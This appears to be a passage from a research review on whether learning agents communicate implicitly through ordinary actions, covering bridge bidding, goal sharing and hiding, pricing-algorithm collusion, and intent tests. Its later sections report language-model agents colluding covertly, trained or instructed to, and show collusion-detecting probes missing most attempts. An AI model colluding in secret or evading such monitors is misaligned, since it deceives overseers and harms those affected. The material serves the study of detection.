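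Their third experiment returned to influence through actions. Each agent learned to predict the others' next actions and used these predictions to estimate its influence, so training no longer needed access to the other agents' networks. Every agent could now influence every other, but earned the bonus only for influencing agents it could see. Total reward reached 392 in Cleanup and 588 in Harvest. The agents still received one another's previous actions as input, and the researchers reported no analysis of what the agents' movements conveyed.

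Later work has treated the bonus mainly as a way to encourage cooperation or exploration. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists it among several added motivations that have led agents to cooperate in Clean Up. To address unhelpful influence, *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a reward term that multiplies an agent's influence on a partner by the partner's reward, so the agent gains when its influence leads to a good result. The partner's reward can include a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which encourages the group to explore. Agents with this reward outperformed those without it in a game designed to mislead agents that explore too little. But they influenced one another through explicit messages, so the experiment did not test whether they could signal through movement.

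### Bids that improve a partner's belief

An agent can also earn a reward for making its partner better informed. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Multi-agent Implicit Communication Through Actions*, tested this in the bidding phase of contract bridge. Two partners each hold 13 cards that the other cannot see. They take turns proposing a contract, which sets how many tricks they must win and which suit, if any, is trumps. Each proposal must outrank the previous one, and the last is binding. In this version the opponents always passed, and a program estimated the score for each contract by assuming perfect play with all the cards visible.

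A bid is an ordinary action because it may become the contract, but it can also inform the partner about the bidder's hand. Tian and colleagues trained one network to predict the partner's cards from the bids so far, and another to choose a bid from these predictions and the player's own cards. In addition to the score, the bidder earned

r_c = D(b*, x) − D(b′, x),

where x is the bidder's actual hand, b′ is the partner's belief about that hand after the bid, b* is the partner's most accurate belief so far, and D measures how far a belief is from the truth. The reward is positive only if the bid makes the partner's belief more accurate than it has been at any point in the deal.

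The two networks trained alternately for eight rounds, so the belief network could learn what the latest bids meant and the bidding network could then take advantage of this. Averaged over six training runs, the full method scored 7.9 per cent higher on 30,000 new deals than players that considered only their own cards.

The researchers also trained a version without the communication reward, and this version is more relevant to spontaneous signalling. It scored higher than the independent players but learned more slowly and less steadily than the full method. Some or all of its advantage may have come from reading cues, since a player with strong clubs has good reason to propose clubs even if nobody is trying to learn about its hand.

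The full method's belief network accurately estimated the strength of each suit from these opening bids. Bridge players often measure a hand's strength by counting 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. Agents that opened with a bid of one club had an average of 4.7 points in clubs and about 2 in each of the other suits. Their partners' beliefs implied 4.8 points in clubs and about 2 in each of the others.

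Bids in the middle of the range provide better evidence of signalling. In these deals, the best contract was always near the bottom or at the top of the range. A contract at levels 3 to 5 never earned more than a lower one and was often much riskier, so the only reason to bid at those levels was to inform the partner. Tian and colleagues found that their trained agents often bid at level 3 with a reasonably strong hand. The partner then bid at level 6 if its own hand was strong and passed otherwise. Like the penalised step in the two-door game, the level 3 bid is a risk worth taking only if the partner responds well. However, the agents they describe were trained with the communication reward, so the game score alone might not have been enough to produce this pattern.

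The communication reward may also have made the agents bid too often. Both players should have passed in 21.5 per cent of the test deals, but those trained with the full method did so in only 18.3 per cent, so in at least 3 per cent of all deals they bid when passing would have been better. Players trained without the communication reward both passed in 22.3 per cent of deals. Tian and colleagues attribute the full method's lower rate to the agents' incentive to communicate.

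### Sharing and hiding a goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent to be informative without a partner. In their setup, Alice knows the goal of each episode, and Bob has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone, knowing only whether Bob will be a friend or a rival. Her objective is

J = E[r] + β I(A; G | S),

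where r is her own reward for the task and I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between her action and the goal, given the current state. If β is positive, she learns to reveal the goal. If it is negative, she learns to hide it.

At each step, the program compares Alice's action probabilities for the actual goal with her average probabilities over all possible goals. The KL divergence between them measures how much her choice reveals about the goal. Alice earns β times this amount at every step, so she can also learn to move towards states where she will reveal more, or less, later.

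In the two-door game with a penalty of 0.4, stepping towards the prize reveals 1 bit and incurs an average penalty of 0.2 per round, so any β above 0.2 per bit makes it worthwhile even with no receiver present. The sender and receiver therefore don't need to discover the signal together. But a sender that always steps away from the prize also reveals 1 bit at the same average penalty. The objective doesn't favour the code that a receiver would expect, so the receiver still has to learn which one the sender uses.

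Strouse and colleagues also developed a version for observers who can see Alice's position but not her actions. It replaces the information in her actions with I(S; G), the mutual information between the state and the goal. They argue that if I(S; G) is zero, Bob cannot use her states to guess the goal better than chance. That is true if he sees one state at random, but not if he sees a sequence. Suppose Alice circles a block clockwise for one goal and anticlockwise for the other. She visits every position equally often for both goals, so I(S; G) is zero, but two successive positions can reveal the goal.

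In two simple games, a second agent, Bob, earned more reward when Alice had learned to share her goal and less when she had learned to hide it. This is good evidence that ordinary actions can be trained to help or hinder an observer. But no observer's response could have shaped Alice's behaviour in training, so her informative movements are not signals in the strict sense, even though her designers wanted them to affect an observer. They could become signals if she later trained with Bob and his responses increased her reward.

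### A code for reserved actions

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave agents a ready-made code instead of a bonus in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*. Their Implicit Channel Protocol uses "scouting actions", which mainly reveal information and either don't affect the rest of the environment or all affect it in the same way. Hints in Hanabi are an example, since every hint uses up one token.

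A shared table assigns a message to each scouting action. At each step, an agent either takes an ordinary action or sends a message. If it sends a message, a separate network chooses which one, and the table converts it into a scouting action. The other agents use the same table to recover the message.

In one version, the table is random but fixed before training. The agents then learn which messages to send using a method that calculates how changing a message would affect the receiver's expected reward, which guides the sender much more directly than trial and error would. In another, the agents first train with an explicit channel. The researchers then map the agents' messages onto scouting actions and continue training without the channel.

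They tested the random table in two games they designed. In Guessing Numbers, each of three agents has a digit that only the others can see. An agent can guess its own digit once, or publicly reveal whether one segment of another agent's digit would be lit on a seven-segment display. Games took an average of 8.63 steps with the protocol and about 12.4 with ordinary learning methods. Since three of these steps are guesses, the protocol reduced the number of hints from about 9.4 to 5.6. A hand-designed code would need only three, because each agent can choose among 14 hints, which is more than enough for its choice to identify the next agent's digit.

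In Revealing Goals, four agents had 50 steps to reach as many goals as possible on a five-by-five grid. Each could see the others' goals but not its own, and could reveal what was in a neighbouring cell. Agents with a random table scored 2.17 times as much as the ordinary learners.

For four-player Hanabi, Wang and colleagues used a coding trick from puzzles in which people have to guess the colour of their own hats. With this trick, one hint can give each partner a different message. The sender works out a number from 0 to 7 for each of its three partners, based on that partner's own hand, which the partner cannot see. It adds the numbers and sends the remainder after dividing by 8. If the numbers are 3, 6 and 7, for example, the total is 16 and the remainder is 0. The first partner can see the other two hands, so it knows their numbers add up to 13. Its own number must be 3, the only number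 from 0 to 7 that brings the total to a multiple of 8. The other two partners work out their numbers the same way.

With this code, the agents averaged 24.91 points out of 25, compared with 23.81 for the Simplified Action Decoder. These scores are from the best of several runs, so they probably overstate typical performance. They show how much information a team can pack into a hint, but the researchers supplied the cleverest part of the code.

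Wang and colleagues call the protocol implicit communication, although a reserved set of interchangeable actions is close to an explicit channel. The hints in Hanabi and Guessing Numbers serve only to inform, but revealing a cell in the grid game can also uncover a goal. Even in Hanabi, the literal content of a hint mattered. When the researchers shuffled the table in six ways and retrained only the choice of actions, some shuffled versions worked better than the original.

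### What each design assumes about the partner

The four designs differ in what they require of the partner during training.

| Design | What the designers add | What training requires of the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, first experiment | A bonus for changing others' action probabilities | Access to the partner's responses to alternative actions |
| Tian and colleagues | A reward for improving the partner's belief | A partner with the same networks, whose belief the program can compare with the true hand |
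| Strouse and colleagues | A reward or penalty for revealing the goal | No partner |
| Wang and colleagues | A code for scouting actions | A partner that uses the same table |

These requirements affect how well a signal is likely to work with a new partner. A partner with a different random table would misread most of the messages from Wang and colleagues' agents. The bridge players could have a similar problem, because each trains with a partner that uses the same networks and so interprets bids the same way. Alice's training does not depend on a particular partner, so she has no way to learn which of her informative actions Bob will understand.

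The bridge and hidden-goal experiments leave little doubt that learning agents can pass useful information through their actions when designers reward them for it. The baseline runs are more relevant to spontaneous signalling. In these, bridge players had no communication reward, and apple collectors saw one another's actions but earned no influence bonus. Both groups did better than agents with less information about their partners, but neither comparison shows whether the partners' actions were signals or only cues.

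Researchers could test whether the task reward alone can maintain a signal by removing the bonus partway through training. In the two-door game, the task reward alone makes signalling worthwhile once the receiver responds strongly enough to the step. If agents in a larger task kept signalling long after the bonus was removed, the task reward would probably be enough to maintain the signal, even if it had not been enough for them to discover it. Tian and colleagues came close to this test by gradually reducing the weight of the communication reward, but they would still need to continue training with that weight at zero and check whether the level 3 bids survived.

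## When does a signal reflect deliberate coordination?

Even if the game score alone was enough to sustain the bridge agents' level 3 bids, the agents might not be making them on purpose. A driver who indicates before every turn learned to do so because it informs other drivers, but does it on an empty road only out of habit.

Whether the driver's signal counts as deliberate depends on the standard. A functional standard requires only that evolution, learning or training favoured the signal for its effect on observers. A causal standard also requires the agent to be ready to act differently if that effect were unavailable. A representational standard is stricter still and requires the agent to have a model of what its partner knows.

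### Favoured for its effect

The functional standard adapts the one biologists use to distinguish signals from cues, replacing evolution with training. Its advantage is that researchers can test it by retraining a sender that has no information to convey, without deciding what, if anything, the agent intends.

The main objection to the functional standard is that it counts as deliberate some signals that nobody would call deliberate. A wasp's stripes evolved because they warn birds away, but the wasp does not choose to display them. The standard explains why a signal exists, but not why an agent gives it on a particular occasion.

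### Acting otherwise if the effect were unavailable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gave a causal account of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. They start with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. They add the agent's probabilities for how the world works and its utility for each result. An agent that takes action a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if

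E[U | a] ≤ max E[U | a′, with O fixed as it would be under a],

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the same condition. U is utility, and the maximum is over a chosen set of alternative actions a′. In other words, once the outcomes are guaranteed, some other action is at least as good.

A trained agent's reward is the obvious choice of utility. Suppose the prize in the two-door game is on the right, the penalty for stepping right is 0.4, and the receiver follows the sender's step. Stepping right earns the pair 0.6, while stepping left earns nothing because the receiver opens the wrong door. If the receiver were certain to open the right-hand door anyway, stepping left would earn 1, and the sender would no longer have a reason to step right. By this definition, the sender therefore intends to affect the receiver's choice.

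The free step is less simple. When the prize is on the left, stepping left earns 1. Even if the receiver is guaranteed to open the left-hand door, stepping right earns less because it still incurs the penalty. The two steps are equally good only if the sender is also guaranteed to avoid the penalty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for this by letting an agent intend to affect several outcomes together, so the sender intends both to influence the receiver and to avoid the penalty.

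*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refined this account to identify which outcomes an agent intends and in which situations. In one example, a spy signals to enemy submarines to send them into minefields. The spy intentionally causes a submarine to go east when the mines are in the east. If the signal never arrives but the submarine happens to go east, the spy did not intentionally cause this, even though the spy wanted it to happen. Similarly, a sender in the two-door game does not intentionally cause a lucky guess by a receiver that missed its step. The spy example also shows that a signal can be deliberate when the two sides are not coordinating.

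Ward and colleagues also corrected a problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of intending a particular result, which required it to be the best result the agent considered possible. Ward and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends videos and earns utility from viewing time. If the best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running, the program intends this under the earlier definition, even though it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can affect.

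Both definitions require knowledge of an agent's beliefs and utility, which nobody can read directly from a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore added a behavioural test. They represent an adaptive agent by a function Γ, which gives the policy that the agent adopts in each version of the environment. The agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it changes the policy:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with the outcome guaranteed),

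where M is the original environment. As before, the guaranteed outcomes must form a minimal set. The behavioural test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utility if the agent always chooses the best policy and changes its behaviour only to gain utility.

Researchers applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent crosses a level to collect a coin. Some agents had trained only with the coin at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of them, these agents ignored it and ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for their behaviour. Agents that had trained with coins in many places collected the coin and stopped heading for the end. By this test, only the agents with varied training intended to get the coin.

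The main objection to the causal standard is that very simple systems can meet it. A thermostat turns off the heating when the room is warm, so by the behavioural test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as maximising utility.

The answer can also depend on how a researcher models the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an agent who diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where hitting one person will stop it before it kills five. If the model treats the collision and the death as separate variables, the agent intends the collision but not the death. If it combines them into one variable, the agent intends the death. The answer can also change with the alternative actions the researcher includes. These choices are easier in the two-door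 game, which has few variables and obvious alternatives.

### Signalling in an influence diagram

Researchers can also work out from the rules of a game whether an agent could have a reason to signal. An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph, with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities, and arrows for what affects or informs what. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, used diagrams with several agents to find out when an agent cares which action it takes. They identified four reasoning patterns and linked each one to a pattern of paths in the diagram. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, describe them as follows:

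- **Direct effect:** an agent's action affects its own utility without depending on anyone else's decision.
- **Manipulation:** an agent affects another agent's utility, and so influences a decision by that agent that matters to the first.
- **Signalling:** an agent has information that matters to both itself and another agent, whose decision affects the first agent's utility.
- **Revealing or denying:** an agent controls whether another agent, whose decision affects its utility, gets some useful information.

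The sender in the two-door game has two of these reasons to care about its step. The first is a direct effect, which comes from the penalty. The second is a signalling pattern, which arises because the prize's location matters to both agents and the receiver's choice determines whether they get the prize.

Pfeffer and Gal proved that the four patterns cover every case in which an agent cares about its decision, if agents make only distinctions that matter. They also proved that whenever a pattern is present, some choice of numbers makes the agent care. With other numbers, it may not care. For example, if the penalty in the two-door game is above 1, the sender does better to take the free step, although the arrows are the same. A signalling pattern therefore shows that an agent could have a reason to signal, but not that it has one in a particular game or that a trained agent acts on it.

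Antos and Pfeffer give an example of a game in which signalling has no point. A card is equally likely to be high, medium or low. Alice sees it and may tell Bob anything she likes. Bob wins $30 if he guesses the card, while Alice wins $10, $5 or $1 if he guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card is. Alice would always like him to guess high, so she has no reason to let her message depend on the card, and Bob has no reason to listen. (The original game has a third player, who also sees the card.)

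Even so, Alice might always say "high" and Bob might always believe her. Antos and Pfeffer point out that neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. Bob wins as often as he would by guessing at random, while Alice gets $10 every time instead of an average of about $5.33. By the causal standard, she intends to affect his guess, because she would have no reason to say "high" if he were certain to guess it anyway. Yet he learns nothing about the card from her message. An agent can therefore intend to influence a partner without informing it, so a test for deliberate communication has to check for both intent and information.

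### Modelling what the partner knows

The representational standard is closest to what people usually mean by telling someone something on purpose. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) developed a formal language in which an agent's model of the world can contain models of other agents, which can themselves contain further models. In the two-door game, a sender that met this standard would model the receiver as considering both doors equally likely. It would step right because the receiver does not yet know where the prize is.

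The standard distinguishes informing a partner from merely triggering a response. Someone who presses a button to call a lift intends to make it come, but doesn't need to think of the lift as knowing anything. A sender could treat its partner the same way. But a sender that models its partner's knowledge should stop signalling once the partner has the information, and look for another signal if the usual one is unavailable.

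The main objection is that simpler rules can produce the same behaviour. A sender might stop signalling whenever its partner faces the prize, without any notion of what its partner knows.

Designers can also build in a model of what other agents know, as they did with the Bayesian Action Decoder's public belief and the bridge agents' belief network. Neither is evidence that agents learn such a model without it being built in.

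### Three audience tests

The two-door game can test these standards if the sender can see whether its signal would be useful. In one version, a screen hides the step from the receiver. In another, the receiver has seen the prize and goes straight to the correct door. In a third, the receiver can see the step but cannot respond, because a machine opens a door at random. The table shows the pair's average reward with a penalty of 0.4.

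| Version of the game | Sender steps towards the prize | Sender always takes the free step |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Nobody can see the step | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Receiver already knows | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Receiver cannot respond | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The signal is worth 0.3 per round in the original game but loses 0.2 per round in each of the other three versions. A sender that chooses its step for the effect on the receiver should therefore stop taking the penalized step in those versions. Unlike the counterfactual tests of listening, these tests change whether the receiver could benefit and measure what the sender does.

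The sender should not have trained on these versions, or it could simply learn to take the free step whenever there is a screen. But a network may also react unpredictably to a screen it has never seen, so the test needs a control, such as placing the same screen where it does not block the receiver's view. If the sender stops signalling only when the screen blocks the view, it is probably responding to whether the receiver can see it. If it stops in both cases, it may just be reacting to an unfamiliar object.

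Another version would come closer to testing the representational standard. The receiver watches the prize go behind the left-hand door, and then a screen blocks its view while the prize moves to the right, in full view of the sender. Suppose the receiver will open the left-hand door unless the sender steps right. A sender that keeps track of what the receiver knows should then step right despite the penalty. A sender with the simple rule "do not signal if the receiver has seen the prize" would take the step that carries no penalty. If the sender stepped right, that would rule out the simplest alternatives, but it would not prove that the sender has a model of its partner's knowledge, since a more complicated rule could produce the same behavior.

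### Signalling out of habit

Most trained senders would probably fail these tests, at least at first. In the original two-door game, the sender's only input is the prize's location, so it has to make the same choice whether or not anyone is watching. Adding an input for the audience after training would not be enough, because the network was never trained to use it.

If the sender keeps incurring the penalty behind a screen that it can see, this is evidence against present planning, in which the sender chooses each step by working out what the receiver will do. But the behavior is not evidence against selection for the effect. The sender may have learned to step right because receivers responded, just as the driver on the empty road learned to indicate because other drivers noticed. If training continued with the screen in place, stepping right would bring no benefit to offset the penalty,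 and the sender should eventually stop doing it.

This difference also affects how researchers apply Ward and colleagues' behavioural test. If they count only the finished network as the agent, and the network cannot detect that an outcome is guaranteed, its policy never changes and it has no intentions by this test. If they include the training process in the agent, retraining can change its policy, so the same sender may pass. This second version is close to the functional standard because it shows what training favours, not what the finished network takes into account.

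No one seems to have published an audience test of the Hanabi agent that sacrificed cards, the agent that stood still when there were no apples, or the pursuers on the torus. Failing such a test would not show that an agent's actions had developed for reasons other than communication.

Passing an audience test can also be misleading, because a change to the situation may affect more than the outcome it is meant to guarantee. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. A simple reading of the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so the model may have recognised the content for the first time or given more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a researcher who shows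 the prize to the receiver should check that the sender is responding to what the receiver knows and not to some other change in the scene.

### High prices without an agreement

Economists face a similar problem with pricing algorithms. If two programs learn to charge high prices, each may be discouraging the other from undercutting it, or neither may have learned that undercutting is profitable. Prices are ordinary actions that a rival can observe, so sellers could use them to communicate implicitly.

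Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, cite Calvano and colleagues (2020) for early evidence that reinforcement-learning agents can arrive at prices above the competitive level. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues studied sellers that used Q-learning to value each price after each recent history of prices. The sellers had no message channel. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers used a forced price cut:

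1. Let the sellers learn until their prices settle.
2. Override one seller's choice and make it charge less for one period.
3. Return control to that seller, and let both follow the strategies they have learned.
4. Record how the rival responds and whether the high prices return.

The rival responded by cutting its own price. After a limited period of punishment, both sellers gradually returned to high prices.

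A seller can make undercutting unprofitable for its rival by responding with low prices of its own. Suppose each seller earns 10 per period when both prices are high and 4 when both are low, and a seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 15. If the rival does not react, undercutting it for one period gains 5. If the rival reacts and both charge low prices for the next three periods, the seller that cut its price first earns 15 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 27 over four periods instead of 40.

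Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argued that imperfect exploration can produce apparently collusive results without sophisticated strategies. A basic Q-learning seller updates its estimate only for the price it actually charges. If it mostly tried low prices when its rival's prices were also low, it may learn that low prices earn little and, as it explores less, never discover that undercutting a high-priced rival would be profitable. Both sellers can then keep their prices high by mistake, with no threat of punishment for undercutting.

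In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), Calvano and colleagues accepted that algorithms sometimes learn high prices even where collusion is impossible by design. They called this spurious collusion, as distinct from genuine collusion, in which the algorithms learn collusive strategies, and examined how the amount and type of exploration affect which one develops. The objection therefore weakens high prices as evidence of collusion much more than it weakens punishment after a forced price cut. A seller that has merely failed to discover undercutting has no particular reason to punish a rival and then return to high prices.

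The forced price cut is not conclusive by itself, because it may put the sellers in a situation they have rarely encountered and for which their estimates are poor. A further check is to freeze one seller's strategy and train a new rival against it for much longer. If the rival learns that undercutting is profitable, the original high prices probably came from incomplete learning. If it learns to keep its price high, the frozen seller's strategy does discourage undercutting.

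Some high prices result from neither incomplete learning nor threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market in which one seller commits to a learning algorithm and another then chooses its best strategy against it. The paper proves that high prices can arise even when neither strategy contains a threat and both sellers are trying to maximise their own revenue. Evidence against incomplete learning therefore does not show that sellers are threatening one another.

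Even a genuine punishment strategy may not be deliberate by the stricter standards. Training may have favoured the price cut because it led the rival to raise its price again, which would satisfy the functional standard. To apply the causal standard, a researcher would fix the rival's future prices and check whether the seller still punished an undercut. A Q-learning table that is no longer being trained would still punish, because it responds only to past prices. If the seller stopped punishing after retraining, that would show what training favours, as with the sender behind the screen. The table also has no separate model of what the rival knows.

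The question now applies to language models too. Rose and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues in which language-model pricing agents reached high prices without instructions to collude. These agents can describe their reasons, but their descriptions may leave out what determined the price.

### Reading a decision or an instruction

Researchers have therefore recently looked for collusion in the internal activity of language-model agents. Their experiments test whether a probe of that activity can detect a decision. They are not evidence of implicit communication, because these agents, unlike the sender or the pricing algorithms, exchange messages.

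Rose and colleagues trained probes on agents instructed to collude. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a card-counting task that the probes had not been trained on, the best method for each of four language models scored 0.99 to 1.00. The probes transferred only partly to environments where collusion emerged without instruction.

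Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that every colluder in the original training data had been instructed to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent had decided to follow it.

They tested this with simulated committees of three to eight agents, mainly copies of the language model Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for one of two options. Some received a private instruction to steer the group towards the option the evidence did not support. Others, the decliners, received the same instruction plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go along with it. The decliners refused in private messages.

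A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that declined to (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe with decliners among its negative examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again, which shows that the probe had relied mostly on the instruction and the note about declining.

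The decliners had not really made a decision, because the added sentence had determined their response. Mohsin and Rahman therefore gave all the agents in another set the same instructions and told them they could choose whether to take part. They trained a second probe to distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused. The table gives the AUROC of both probes.

| Comparison | Probe trained with decliners | Probe trained on free choices |
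|---|---|---|
| Colluders and decliners, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and decliners, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents free to choose, joined or refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

All the free-choice agents had the same instruction, so the instruction cannot explain the probe's score of 0.98 on scenarios outside its training data. This score is better evidence that the activity contains information about what an agent has decided. The scores with the instruction removed are harder to interpret because the edited context was unlike the probes' training data.

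The free-choice probe was still a weak detector. When its threshold was set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of non-colluding groups, its best version caught only 45 per cent of collusion attempts before the vote. Its worst false alarms came from agents that had coordinated honestly in private. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe detects private agreement more than hidden intent.

They also trained some agents to collude, so that no instruction to collude appeared in the context. Both probes gave these agents higher scores than agents with honest training, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.928. The probes therefore respond to something besides the text of an instruction. It could be a goal, a decision or a trace of the colluders' messages used in training, but the experiment does not distinguish between these.

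A probe for a sender's model of its partner would need equally careful comparisons. A probe trained on rounds with and without a screen could succeed by detecting the screen. The rounds should end with the same scene in front of the sender and differ only in whether the receiver had earlier seen the prize. Even then, the probe might detect the sender's memory of that event rather than a model of what the receiver knows. The researcher would also have to edit the activity that the probe reads and check whether the sender starts or stops incurring the penalty.
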